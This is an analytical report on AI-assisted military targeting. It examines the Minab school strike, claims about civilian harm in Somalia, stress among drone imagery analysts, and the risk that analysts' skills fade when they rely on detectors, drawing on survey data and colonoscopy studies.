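Some errors are closer to the kind that detectors are built to correct. The New York Times describes a strike in Ramadi, Iraq, in November 2015, after American forces saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into an Islamic State fighting position. A military review found that the object was a child, who died. A detector might have labelled the child as a person, but it might also have failed because few training images show someone being dragged. The case comes from more than 1,300 confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties, in which the newspaper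 found a pattern of flawed intelligence and rushed targeting.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek analysis, gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other counts differ slightly.

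The school had once been part of a naval base. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. The American target record still listed the site as military. Just Security reports that the main finding of a preliminary military inquiry was outdated coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

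An image from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings at the school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that an analyst spotted the changes at the site in 2019 and logged them in a system with no connection to the main military database. The Decoder reports that a note identifying the school existed but never reached the target list.

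Officials had later chances to catch the mistake. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software contained repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Pentagon had also cut the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths, Turse reported in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (July 2026). In Erfan's summary, the team at US Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site.

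The pace of the campaign made each of these gaps more dangerous. O'Connor reports that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month. If only one target record in 1,000 were as badly out of date as Minab's, a list of 13,000 would contain 13 such records.

### Did software pick out the school?

No public source shows that a detector marked the school in an image. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that human error was more probable. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who thought the compound had probably been on a target list compiled over decades. Reviewers would normally check such a target again in the day or two before a strike. If something seemed odd, they could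 ask for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

Bloomberg later reported that Maven Smart System recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The system could have made that recommendation from the old database entry alone, without a detector finding anything at the site.

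Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, goes further than the article, which lists outdated intelligence and staff cuts as well as over-reliance on AI. Staff seem to have relied too much on Maven to catch errors. It helped them condense hours of work on target lists into minutes, and some at Central Command reportedly also expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. When it flagged nothing, they may have assumed the record was sound. This would be automation bias, and it is compatible with the earlier reports that people made the original mistake.

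Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. It has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags errors that human reviewers missed. The addition suggests that such a check was feasible, though it doesn't prove that the earlier version malfunctioned. Central Command has also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

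Image-comparison software could have flagged the new wall and playground. But detecting them again would have achieved little if the result had gone into the same unconnected system as the analyst's 2019 note. A detector trained only on military objects would probably have left the schoolyard unmarked, just as it would an ordinary quiet part of the base, so a reviewer could not have told the two apart. Checking Iranian business listings, where Albergotti notes the school appeared, would have been easier and required no imagery.

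Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error, and that militaries don't get features that would protect civilians because they rarely ask for them.

The Pentagon's account might show what Maven recommended and on what basis. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the account until after the midterm elections on 3 November. It was still unpublished on 26 November.

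### Strikes in which computer vision did play a part

The clearest published example of a detection leading to a strike is from October 2019, during the American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026) writes in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, an article for The Intercept, that most American surveillance was aimed at Baghdadi's compound when Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, known as Barakat. He said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.

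The detector did well by the usual measures because it found a real vehicle that people had overlooked, but it could not tell who was inside. If Barakat's account is right, the detection helped to kill civilians whom a worse detector would have missed. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only this year, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

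In a second example, the role of machine detection is less certain. In early 2024 Moore, a Central Command official, said that the military had been using computer vision to identify possible threats during a period of strikes in the Middle East. *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, an article from The Independent reposted by Newswav, reports that the military later judged it "more likely than not" that one of the strikes had killed two civilians. Moore's remark makes it plausible that a detector helped to find that target, but it doesn't show which object the detector marked, or whether the deaths resulted from a wrong detection, a poor judgement about a correct one, or the effects of the blast nearby.

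### Did Maven increase civilian deaths in Somalia?

Shabibi's article also tries to measure Maven's effect on a whole campaign. Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces, in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the version of the article that Airwars published. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, had been recording alleged American strikes in the country since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years on either side. The table takes his figures from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) and adds deaths per strike, calculated from those figures.

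| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from there being more strikes. At the earlier average number of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher death rate accounts for only about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

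Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump also loosened the rules for strikes by designating part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where commanders no longer needed near certainty that a strike would spare civilians. The looser rules applied throughout the later period but only in the last months of the earlier one. They could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without Maven. Changes in where the fighting took place, or in how thoroughly people reported casualties, could have affected the figures too. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the available cases are too few to establish AI's role.

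But Maven may still have caused some of the increase in strikes, since software that finds more targets can lead to more strikes. The figures are most useful as evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes safer for civilians, because they show no such improvement. That evidence is weak, though, because looser rules could have hidden one.

A fairer test would compare strikes that drew on a machine detection with strikes that did not, from the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets. That requires knowing which strikes drew on detections. The number of Maven-aided strikes in Iraq and Syria is classified, and a US military spokesperson told Airwars and The Independent that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes, as Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reported in March. If that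 is literally true, the military can't test its own claims about Maven's accuracy in strikes. The necessary record could be quite short, consisting of the stored detection and the analyst's decision, attached to the strike file.

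## What does the work do to analysts' mental health?

Many video analysts keep watching after a strike to confirm that it destroyed the target. Associated Press (2013) reported from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia that analysts there repeatedly saw explosions, carnage and damage assessments on their screens. Most of what outsiders know about the psychological effects comes from surveys of analysts in the Distributed Common Ground System (DCGS), the US Air Force's network of ground stations. Roughly a quarter reported high emotional exhaustion and a sixth reported high distress, but only about one in 50 had severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

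### How many analysts are in distress?

*Main Sources of Occupational Stress and Symptoms of Burnout, Clinical Distress* (Prince, Chappelle and colleagues, 2012) compared 411 DCGS analysts with 152 technical staff from the same units and 200 airmen in support and logistics jobs at the same bases. The 2011 survey was anonymous, and about 30 percent of the people in participating units answered it.

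The researchers used three standard questionnaires. The first measures burnout, which psychologists usually define as a combination of exhaustion, cynicism about the job and a low sense of accomplishment. It has five questions on exhaustion, each scored from 0 (never) to 6 (daily). A total of 20 or more counts as high, which means feeling exhausted by work about once a week or more often. The second has 45 questions about mood, relationships and work over the past week, and the threshold for high distress is 63 points out of 180. The third covers 17 symptoms of post-traumatic stress over the past month, with a threshold of 50 points out of 85.

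In *Sources and Levels of Stress among 70th Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Wing*, Prince, Chappelle and colleagues (2015) later gave the same questionnaires to a unit that mostly analyses intercepted communications and rarely works with combat imagery. Its 1,223 intelligence operators are a useful comparison.

| Share above the threshold | DCGS analysts | DCGS technical staff | Support airmen | 70th Wing operators |
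|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion | 27% | 11% | 8% | 16% |
| Cynicism | 21% | 12% | 10% | 14% |
| Distress | 16% | 8% | 3% | 12% |
| Post-traumatic symptoms | 1.6% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 1.9% |

A summary table in the 2012 report lists cynicism among analysts at 27 percent and distress among support airmen at 7 percent. The lower figures in this section match the report's counts and significance tests.

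Analysts were clearly more exhausted and distressed than the other people at their bases, but the low response rate makes the exact figures doubtful. If the 70 percent who did not respond were highly distressed only as often as the technical staff, about 10 percent of all analysts would be highly distressed. The figures could also be too low, because analysts who fear losing their security clearances may hide their symptoms.

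The strain had not eased five years later. *Reassessment of Self-Reported Behavioral Health Habits and Other Issues* (Prince, Goodman and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 1,717 active-duty DCGS analysts, about a third of those eligible. In results published later, apparently for the same people, 29 percent had high exhaustion and 19 percent had high distress.

These figures are easily confused with those for drone pilots, who fly the aircraft and fire the weapons. WRVO (2011) reported a Pentagon study in which 29 percent of drone pilots were burned out and 17 percent clinically distressed, almost the same rates as for analysts. Later figures for the two groups were less similar. Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues (2014), in *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, repeated an earlier survey of drone operators, and Prince and colleagues give the operators'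 rate of high distress as 11 percent.

Reviewers have also confused the groups. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review of drones and trauma, reports that 12.9 percent of "intelligence coordinators" had high exposure to combat through their screens and 39 percent had moderate exposure. Those are the 2011 figures for DCGS analysts, but an intelligence coordinator is normally a member of a drone crew.

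### What the thresholds leave out

Burnout looks common or rare depending on the definition. The full syndrome combines exhaustion, cynicism and a low sense of accomplishment, and only 2.5 percent of DCGS analysts met the thresholds for all three. Most still thought they did useful work. In 2011 just 6 percent had a low sense of accomplishment, about the same as in the comparison groups. Exhausted analysts may well miss a launcher on a night shift, even if they believe in the mission and so don't have the full syndrome.

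Post-traumatic stress disorder is a lasting reaction to a traumatic event. People relive the event, avoid reminders of it and stay on edge. Clinicians can't diagnose it from the checklist without an interview, and some of the checklist's questions are not specific to trauma. A copy published by the U.S. Navy Bureau of Medicine and Surgery includes questions about trouble sleeping, irritability and difficulty concentrating, all of which rotating night shifts can cause. Tired people may therefore score higher than they would from trauma alone.

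The low rates could also be underestimates. The diagnostic criteria in use in 2011 required a response of intense fear, helplessness or horror, and an analyst safe in Virginia might feel guilt or anger instead. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* suggests that drone operators' low rates may partly reflect stigma, or diagnostic criteria that exclude them because they were never in physical danger.

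### Long hours or violent images?

When Prince and colleagues asked the 411 analysts to name their main sources of stress, the most common answers were long hours and too few staff. Problems with leaders and extra duties came next, followed by the strain of fighting a war from home. Exposure to combat was not among the top answers. The report quotes one person in this line of work as saying "the stress lingers after the 12-hour shift is over". Another compared how the brain hurts at the end of a night to how feet ache after a long march.

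People on evening or night shifts had three times the odds of high distress that day workers had. If 10 percent of day workers were highly distressed, for example, 25 percent of shift workers would be. People who worked 50 hours or more a week had twice the odds of high exhaustion. Those who slept four hours or less before work had about four times the odds of high distress, though distress also keeps people awake. In a survey from 2013 and 2014, 65 percent of analysts and 62 percent of support personnel regularly slept six hours or less, but 17 percent of analysts had increased their drinking, compared with 8 percent of support personnel.

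Analysts mentioned the constant vigilance needed to follow several visual and audio sources at once, which fits the evidence that watching for rare events is hard work even when nothing happens. They did not list boredom among their main complaints. Monotony may still make a shift worse, but these surveys didn't measure it separately.

Analysts who work from their home country face a different kind of strain because they move quickly between combat and family life. Psychologist Alan Ogle told NPR in *The Warfare May Be Remote But The Trauma Is Real* (2017) that analysts go "from combat to cul-de-sac in a short drive". They return to their roles as spouses and parents ten or fifteen minutes after making life-and-death decisions.

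Violent images seem to matter, even though few analysts named them. In the 2011 survey, the odds of serious symptoms of distress were 3.5 times as high among analysts with high exposure to combat on screen as among those with low exposure, though the true ratio could plausibly be from 1.4 to 8.8. The researchers apparently calculated each of these ratios separately, so night shifts may account for some of the difference if analysts who work nights also see more violence.

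The comparison with the 70th Wing suggests the same. Its operators also complained about workload and staffing, and more than a third worked shifts, but they rarely saw combat imagery and were less exhausted than DCGS analysts. The two groups differed in other ways, including whom they worked for, so the gap can't all be due to the images.

Prince and colleagues concluded that exposure to combat raised distress but not post-traumatic symptoms. The survey was too small to support the conclusion about post-traumatic symptoms. Only six analysts scored above the post-traumatic threshold, and only 32 of the 249 who answered the exposure questions had high exposure. Even if high exposure had tripled the risk, the researchers would have expected one or two cases in that group.

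A later study of US intelligence personnel, described in Ogle's *Remote Combat Readiness and Resiliency*, did find that those who had seen more graphic events had more symptoms of traumatic stress. The personnel reported at least as much exposure to such events as a sample of special operations troops, although they saw them on a screen. American casualties, civilian casualties and enemy atrocities were each linked to more symptoms.

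### Responsibility and moral injury

Decisions can harm analysts, as can the images they see. Someone who reported "no children" before a strike that killed one may feel guilt or shame without the fear that defines post-traumatic stress. Psychologists call this moral injury, but they disagree about what the term covers. *Moral Injury* (2019), a review of the research, contrasts two influential accounts. Jonathan Shay described a wound caused when someone in authority betrays what is right in a high-stakes situation. Brett Litz and colleagues included doing, failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about acts that violate one's deepest moral beliefs. Both accounts would cover an analyst whose commander ignored a warning, but only Litz's covers one who made an honest mistake.

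The usual questionnaire for moral injury has nine items about events that troubled a person morally. Researchers disagree about whether the answers measure two things or three. A more basic problem is that a high score doesn't distinguish going through such an event from being injured by it, and a person can go through one without lasting harm.

The most recent study, *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, 2026), used this questionnaire with about 370 people from drone crews, not DCGS analysts. Moral injury was most strongly linked to events that involved noncombatants or left people feeling responsible. Exposure to combat events mattered about twice as much as support from colleagues and leaders. The direction of cause is uncertain, because people with a moral injury may feel more responsible when they look back. In all these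 studies, the worst affected may also have left the service before anyone could survey them.

Analysts probably share some of this risk, since they too identify people before a strike and see the result. They are less directly involved in firing the weapon, which could make them feel less responsible. But they may have little control over what others do with their warnings, as the screeners in Uruzgan found.

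### Psychologists and chaplains on the floor

By 2013 a chaplain and a psychologist were walking among the analysts at Langley, according to *Combat Stress Felt Far From Front Lines*, an Associated Press story republished by ESPN Sioux Falls. *Easing Stress of 'Death TV' for Remotely Located Warriors* (2016) reports that the Air Force's surgeon general was placing mental health teams inside remote units. Prince and colleagues describe a full team as a physician and a psychologist, each with a technician. Team members with the right clearance can talk to an analyst about what happened on a shift, which clinicians at an ordinary clinic often can't do. Easier access matters because only about a quarter of the 70th Wing staff with serious symptoms of distress said they were getting treatment for anxiety or depression.

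Ogle writes that units have found significant benefits for health and performance from embedded staff, but gives no figures. The surveys offer little support for a large effect. In the earlier surveys, 14 to 16 percent of DCGS analysts reported high distress, compared with 19 percent in 2016, after the teams had arrived. This increase doesn't show that the teams failed, because the work may have become harder and analysts who trust a psychologist may be more willing to admit distress. A fair test would compare units that have a team with similar units that don't, or introduce teams to different units at different times.

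Units have also trained analysts to help each other. Sutton's *Tactical Psychological First Aid in the Distributed Common Ground System* describes introducing a technique designed for the immediate aftermath of disasters and terrorism. Ogle recommends short team discussions after difficult shifts, and says analysts reported less distress when supervisors understood the work and regularly checked on them. Colon Rivera and colleagues studied drone crews and linked support from leaders especially to weaker feelings of betrayal, but that support did not consistently reduce the effect of violent events.

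Prince and colleagues put more weight on changing the work itself. They recommended steadier shift rotations, training time during working hours, and filling vacancies before taking on more missions. They warned that without such changes, medical care would only treat the symptoms. This advice is better supported because distress is closely linked to hours, shifts and sleep, although nobody has published a trial of it on analysts.

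### What would automated detection change?

The DCGS surveys date from 2011 to 2016, before Project Maven's first algorithms reached users, so they can't show how detectors affect analysts' mental health. Penn State's *Human Machine Integration and Service Member Well Being* reviews work with robots and drones, and cites research finding that drone operators have at least the same mental health problems as people in more conventional roles. That evidence concerns operating a machine remotely, and checking a detector's output could affect analysts quite differently.

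The effect on analysts' mental health depends largely on how managers use the time that detectors save. Suppose each drone feed shows ten minutes of violence in a 12-hour shift. If software lets one analyst handle three feeds instead of one, the larger gain that Drew Cukor hoped for, that analyst could see 30 minutes of violence per shift instead of ten.

| Arrangement | Hours per analyst | Minutes of violence per analyst |
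|---|---|---|
| One feed, no detector | 12 | 10 |
| Three feeds with a detector | 12 | 30 |
| Three feeds with a detector, shorter shift | 4 | 10 |

In the second row, the analyst no longer has quiet hours, sees three times as much violence and makes three times as many grave judgements. In the third, the Air Force keeps all its analysts and gives them shorter shifts, so they see as much violence as before but have eight more hours to rest. That would probably help, since long hours are among the best-documented sources of strain. However, officials have mostly talked about getting more work out of each analyst, and a detector doesn't remove the need for night shifts as long as somebody has to be on duty around the clock.

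Quiet periods may also do some good. An analyst who has just watched people die can recover somewhat while the camera circles an empty road. Software that immediately sends the next alert takes that time away. But if the software kept a record of what each analyst had seen that week, it could send the next violent scene to someone else.

Social media content moderators are partly comparable to imagery analysts, because software also sends them a stream of images that may be violent. Studies of moderators can show how seeing mostly the worst material affects people. But moderators only decide whether to remove an image, so these studies would reveal little about the effects of responsibility on analysts, who may help decide whether to kill the people they see.

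Faster decisions could make that responsibility heavier. An analyst who had 18 seconds to approve a detection, and later learned that the people were civilians, might feel guilty and betrayed by the leaders who set the pace. Others might blame the software and feel less guilt. Armed forces could test for these effects by giving analysts the same questionnaires before and after introducing a detector, and by recording each person's hours, exposure to violent footage and strike decisions. To reliably detect a fall in the share of analysts with high distress from 16 to 12 percent, they would need about 1,200 analysts with the detector and 1,200 without, more than answered the 2016 survey. Following the same people over time and comparing their average scores would require far fewer analysts.

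## How are analysts' skills, training and staffing changing?

Lopez, in *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown*, reports that Susan Kalweit, then NGA's director of analysis, sorted analysts' work into four groups, according to whether the place and the activity were each known or unknown. Around 2018 Kalweit estimated that analysts might be spending as much as half their time on familiar activity in places that everybody was already watching. Kalweit put the share spent on unknown activity in unknown places at less than 10 percent, and thought people were most needed there. These were a manager's estimates and may not have come from a time study. Kalweit wanted software to take over the routine watching so that analysts could look elsewhere.

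Whitworth's goals for NGA in 2025 included trust between analysts and AI systems, according to Albon's *Geospatial-intelligence agency aims for more AI resources in 2025* (2025). The agency had also created two director posts for AI standards and programmes, and an executive director to lead AI operations. In June 2026 Rear Admiral Michael Baker, its associate operations director, said that every new recruit has to prove some ability in AI and data management, and that all staff have to take training in both (Nextgov, *Want to join NGA?*, 2026). Three months earlier, an NGA vacancy notice for imagery analysts had listed experience with computer vision only as desirable.

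Baker did not say what the training covers. Someone can be good at questioning a chatbot and not know how often a detector misses launchers under trees. NGA's exam outline for imagery analysts omits machine detections, so a candidate could pass without knowing how to judge one.

Many staff are worried about their jobs. Pierson calls this "professional displacement anxiety" and traces it to careers built on personal judgement. In April 2026, Sasha Muth, NGA's deputy director of human development, acknowledged a lot of fear among employees that their jobs would go away, according to CyberScoop's *Spy agency officials say job loss anxiety, moving fast ‘safely’*. Muth expects the change to take three to five years.

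### Did 20 people replace 2,000?

Public figures don't show whether NGA needs fewer analysts than before. Nextgov puts the agency's workforce at about 14,500, including military staff and contractors, but not all of them are analysts. The agency is also hiring again after the Trump administration's 2025 cuts, and it is unclear how many people left. Any change in the number of analysts since Maven began could therefore be due to budgets and politics as much as to software.

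Officials and companies prefer to cite a comparison from Probasco's 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It compares the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell of about 20 people with the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The researchers interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. Probasco gives no footnote for the staffing figures and doesn't say how anyone measured the two cells' performance.

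Probasco writes that the newer cell had its 20 or so people "in" it, while the older one "benefitted from" its much larger staff, so the larger figure may include people who supported the cell from elsewhere. The figure of 20 probably leaves out similar support. At least 21 companies helped develop the system, and some of their engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises. The people who label images and train the detectors are also unlikely to be among the 20.

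The two cells' tasks differed too. The corps' exercises, called Scarlet Dragon, began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets, whereas the 2003 cell was looking for a real enemy in wartime. Communications and weapons had also improved over 20 years. CSIS calls the comparison the most striking public measure of the system's productivity, but its only evidence is the passage from Probasco. The saving in staff could still be large. If a fair count were 500 people in the 2003 cell and 100 in the new one, the new cell would need a fifth as many.

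### Why checking may not keep people in practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people who supervise machines may become worse at doing the work themselves. She was writing mainly about industrial control rooms. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, including noticing when the machine has failed and taking over. But skills fade without use, and people learn which methods work only by trying them and seeing the results. Conditions are often unusual when a machine fails, so the person taking over needs more skill than normal but has had less practice. The first generation of supervisors can manage because they once did the job by hand, which their successors never did. The people who watch the most reliable machines may therefore need the most training.

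An analyst who checks detections is busier than someone watching dials. Judging hundreds of detections a day is good practice in telling launchers from lorries, but not in deciding where to look or in learning a valley's normal appearance well enough to notice a new track. If Bainbridge is right, analysts who see only what the software flags should lose their ability to search sooner than their ability to recognise what they find. Analysts who use the detections as cues but still search the whole scene should lose less of both skills.

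There is little evidence from imagery analysts themselves. Hollock wrote in 2017 that video analysts' skill with still images "typically atrophies" because they worked only on video, even though they had to stay qualified in both. The paper drew partly on email interviews with four specialists, but this claim was Hollock's own, and nobody had tested the analysts. One of the four, who led a video team, worried that people who did only video would lose their more advanced analytical skills. Another said the skills needed for slow, deliberate targeting had been fading during years of fast counterterrorism work. These impressions are plausible and fit Bainbridge's argument, but the cause was a change in the analysts' tasks rather than the use of machine detection.

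NGA officials have similar worries about AI. Nextgov reports that a deputy director of human development feared employees would depend on it so much that their skills would atrophy. If Nextgov is referring to Muth's remarks in April, its account may be too narrow. CyberScoop quotes her as fearing that the agency would "lose a lot of our expertise" by automating functions without doing enough to modernise job requirements. Bad hiring could cause that loss even if no individual's skills declined.

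### Evidence from colonoscopy

The best-known measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious places on the live video, so the task is somewhat like watching drone video.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They worked at four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 and had it on for some days and off for others. The study compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The true fall could plausibly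 be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, said that these were the first real-world data that might indicate deskilling from AI in colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, however, that nobody randomly assigned the examinations to the two periods, so the season or a change in patients could explain the fall in adenoma detection. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower in the later period. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* that factors other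 than AI might have influenced the findings.

A doctor quoted by The Hospitalist said that his detection rate could vary by 8 percent or more by chance in such a small dataset. That is about right for one person, because the doctors averaged only 38 unaided examinations each per period, which would typically put an individual's rate off by about seven percentage points. Chance is a much weaker explanation for the combined result, because chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in 100. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed, so the study offers no sign that doctors missed more of those.

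*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a newer trial, found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had detection software, while they used it and after it was taken away. The Norwegian rates are for polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so they are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

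| Doctors | Before the software | Using it | Without it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. They seem to have kept some of that gain afterwards, but the retained gain almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. Some of these doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, in one case only 14, so the overall rate depended more on the others. The experienced doctors neither gained nor lost significantly.

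The Norwegian result weakens the case for deskilling but doesn't refute it. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a final rate anywhere from about 23 to 31 percent, so a moderate loss is still possible. The Polish doctors were also still using the software on other days and may have got used to waiting for a mark to appear, whereas the Norwegian doctors had to work without it permanently. The Polish fall could be due to this habit or to a loss of skill, and neither study can distinguish the two. A habit might disappear soon after people stop using the software, but a lost skill would take longer to rebuild.

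No public study appears to have tested the same imagery analysts' unaided search before and after they started using a detector, so it is unknown how fast their skill fades, if it does, or how much practice would restore it. Such a study would not be very hard to run. To reliably detect a fall in the hit rate from 80 to 70 percent, researchers would need about 290 targets in each round, so 29 analysts could search for ten each. The first round would require analysts who have not yet started using the detector, and there are fewer of them every year.

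### Five ways to keep people able to search

Bainbridge recommended letting supervisors do the job by hand for a short time on every shift or, if that was impractical, practise on a simulator. Imagery organisations have several ways of doing something similar, but no published trials seem to have compared them on analysts.

New analysts could search without a detector for their first months to learn what a full search involves and get some idea of their own miss rate. The Norwegian trial modestly supports this, because doctors with limited experience found more polyps with the software but showed no clear lasting benefit from having used it. However, an analyst who then spends five years checking the detector's boxes could still lose the skill. Having analysts search each important image before they see the boxes would give them practice throughout their careers, but every such image would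 need a full search.

Regular drills take less time, since an hour a week is 2.5 percent of a 40-hour week. But the images need to be chosen carefully, because launchers are rare in live scenes. If one live scene in 1,000 contains a launcher, an analyst who searches unaided for an hour a week, at two minutes a scene, will find one about every 33 weeks. Old images with known answers, chosen so that one in ten contains a launcher, would give the analyst three launchers an hour and immediate feedback. Part of the drill could use new images in which the detector found nothing, to help check for launchers it missed.

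Practising on a detector's known failures would teach analysts when to distrust it. Probasco reports that soldiers switched a detector off when they noticed its accuracy getting worse, and noticing that requires knowing what good performance looks like. Analysts could also learn a model's weaknesses by helping to build it, and Kalweit said NGA had its greatest successes when analysts and developers worked side by side. But a retrained model may fail in new places, so the exercises must change with it. Becker and colleagues found that students improved only on the target they had practised, which suggests that studying a model's past misses may not help with a new kind of launcher.

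Rotation gives people longer periods of unaided work, for example on a region where no detector performs well. Hollock shows how much training it can take to keep people qualified for several jobs. A video analyst needed about 44 weeks of training, much of it on still images, and had to study to requalify in still imagery every 18 months. In theory commanders could move these analysts between video and stills during the day, but they very rarely did. Hollock concluded that the Air Force would do better to let people specialise. One interviewee raised a good objection, asking what video specialists would do in a war against a strong opponent whose defences kept the drones away. Analysts who depend on a detector would be in a similar position if the enemy found a way to deceive it.

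Tests of manual skill show whether the other methods are working. A test every 18 months is probably too infrequent, since people can study for it and then stop practising. Small tests are also a poor way to judge individuals, because an analyst who finds 16 of 20 launchers might have a true hit rate of about 56 to 94 percent. Combining a whole team's results would give a much more reliable warning of declining skills.

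Weekly drills look like the best choice for an organisation that can adopt only one of these, because they maintain the skill and produce a running record of it. They could easily include examples of the detector's failures. However, managers would have to keep the hour free, because training is easy to cancel when there is a queue of alerts.

### How will novices become experts?

Today's senior analysts learned largely on routine images. In the system Hollock describes, new Air Force analysts spent over five months in technical school, then practised away from live operations before working on real still images. At some sites they could move to video after another six to twelve months. They learned video work almost entirely during real missions, with an instructor supervising them for four to six weeks.

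Easy cases are useful to beginners because an instructor can tell at once whether the answer is right. If software handles the launchers standing in the open, beginners will see mostly doubtful objects, which often even the instructor won't be able to identify. The familiar places that Kalweit wanted to hand to machines are also where beginners can learn the most about how a place normally looks and what activity is normal there.

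Software can also improve training. A novice could study 200 images of confirmed launchers in less than seven hours, at two minutes each, and learn the correct answer after each one. Seeing that many on live shifts might take years. Drawing the labels that detectors learn from could also be useful work for apprentices because it forces them to look closely, as long as someone experienced checks the results. Baker hopes the AI agent he already uses at work will eventually help train him.

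However, an archive mostly contains things that somebody has already recognised. Novices cannot easily learn from it how to follow one port for months, as Diana Cussons did at Medmenham, until a small change looks wrong to them. They therefore also need a few places of their own to search by hand, even if a detector could search them faster.

Agencies may be tempted to hire fewer novices once software does the simple work. Suppose an agency loses five experts a year and replaces them with juniors it hired eight years earlier. If it now hires only two juniors a year, it will start to run short of experts after eight years, and the shortage will grow by three every year. CyberScoop reports that NGA is reconsidering what qualifications entry-level jobs should require. Breaking Defense quotes Bredenkamp promising "career pathways" for all employees, but the agency has not explained publicly how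 a beginner who mostly checks detections would become a senior analyst.

### The case that freed time deepens expertise

Kalweit's figures suggest that if software halved the time analysts spent on familiar activity in familiar places, and they spent all the time saved on the unknown, the share of their time spent on the unknown would rise from 10 to 35 percent. They would search unfamiliar ground and test explanations for what they found, which is much better practice than looking at the same airfield every morning. Automation could then make analysts better at searching, the opposite of what Bainbridge feared.

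This depends on managers letting analysts keep the time they save. NGA's data is growing so fast that analysts could easily spend that time checking more detections. Bredenkamp (2026), in *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement*, told Congress that object detection lets analysts triage, exploit and disseminate intelligence rapidly. An agency that measures its success by that speed has little reason to set aside time for searches that may find nothing.

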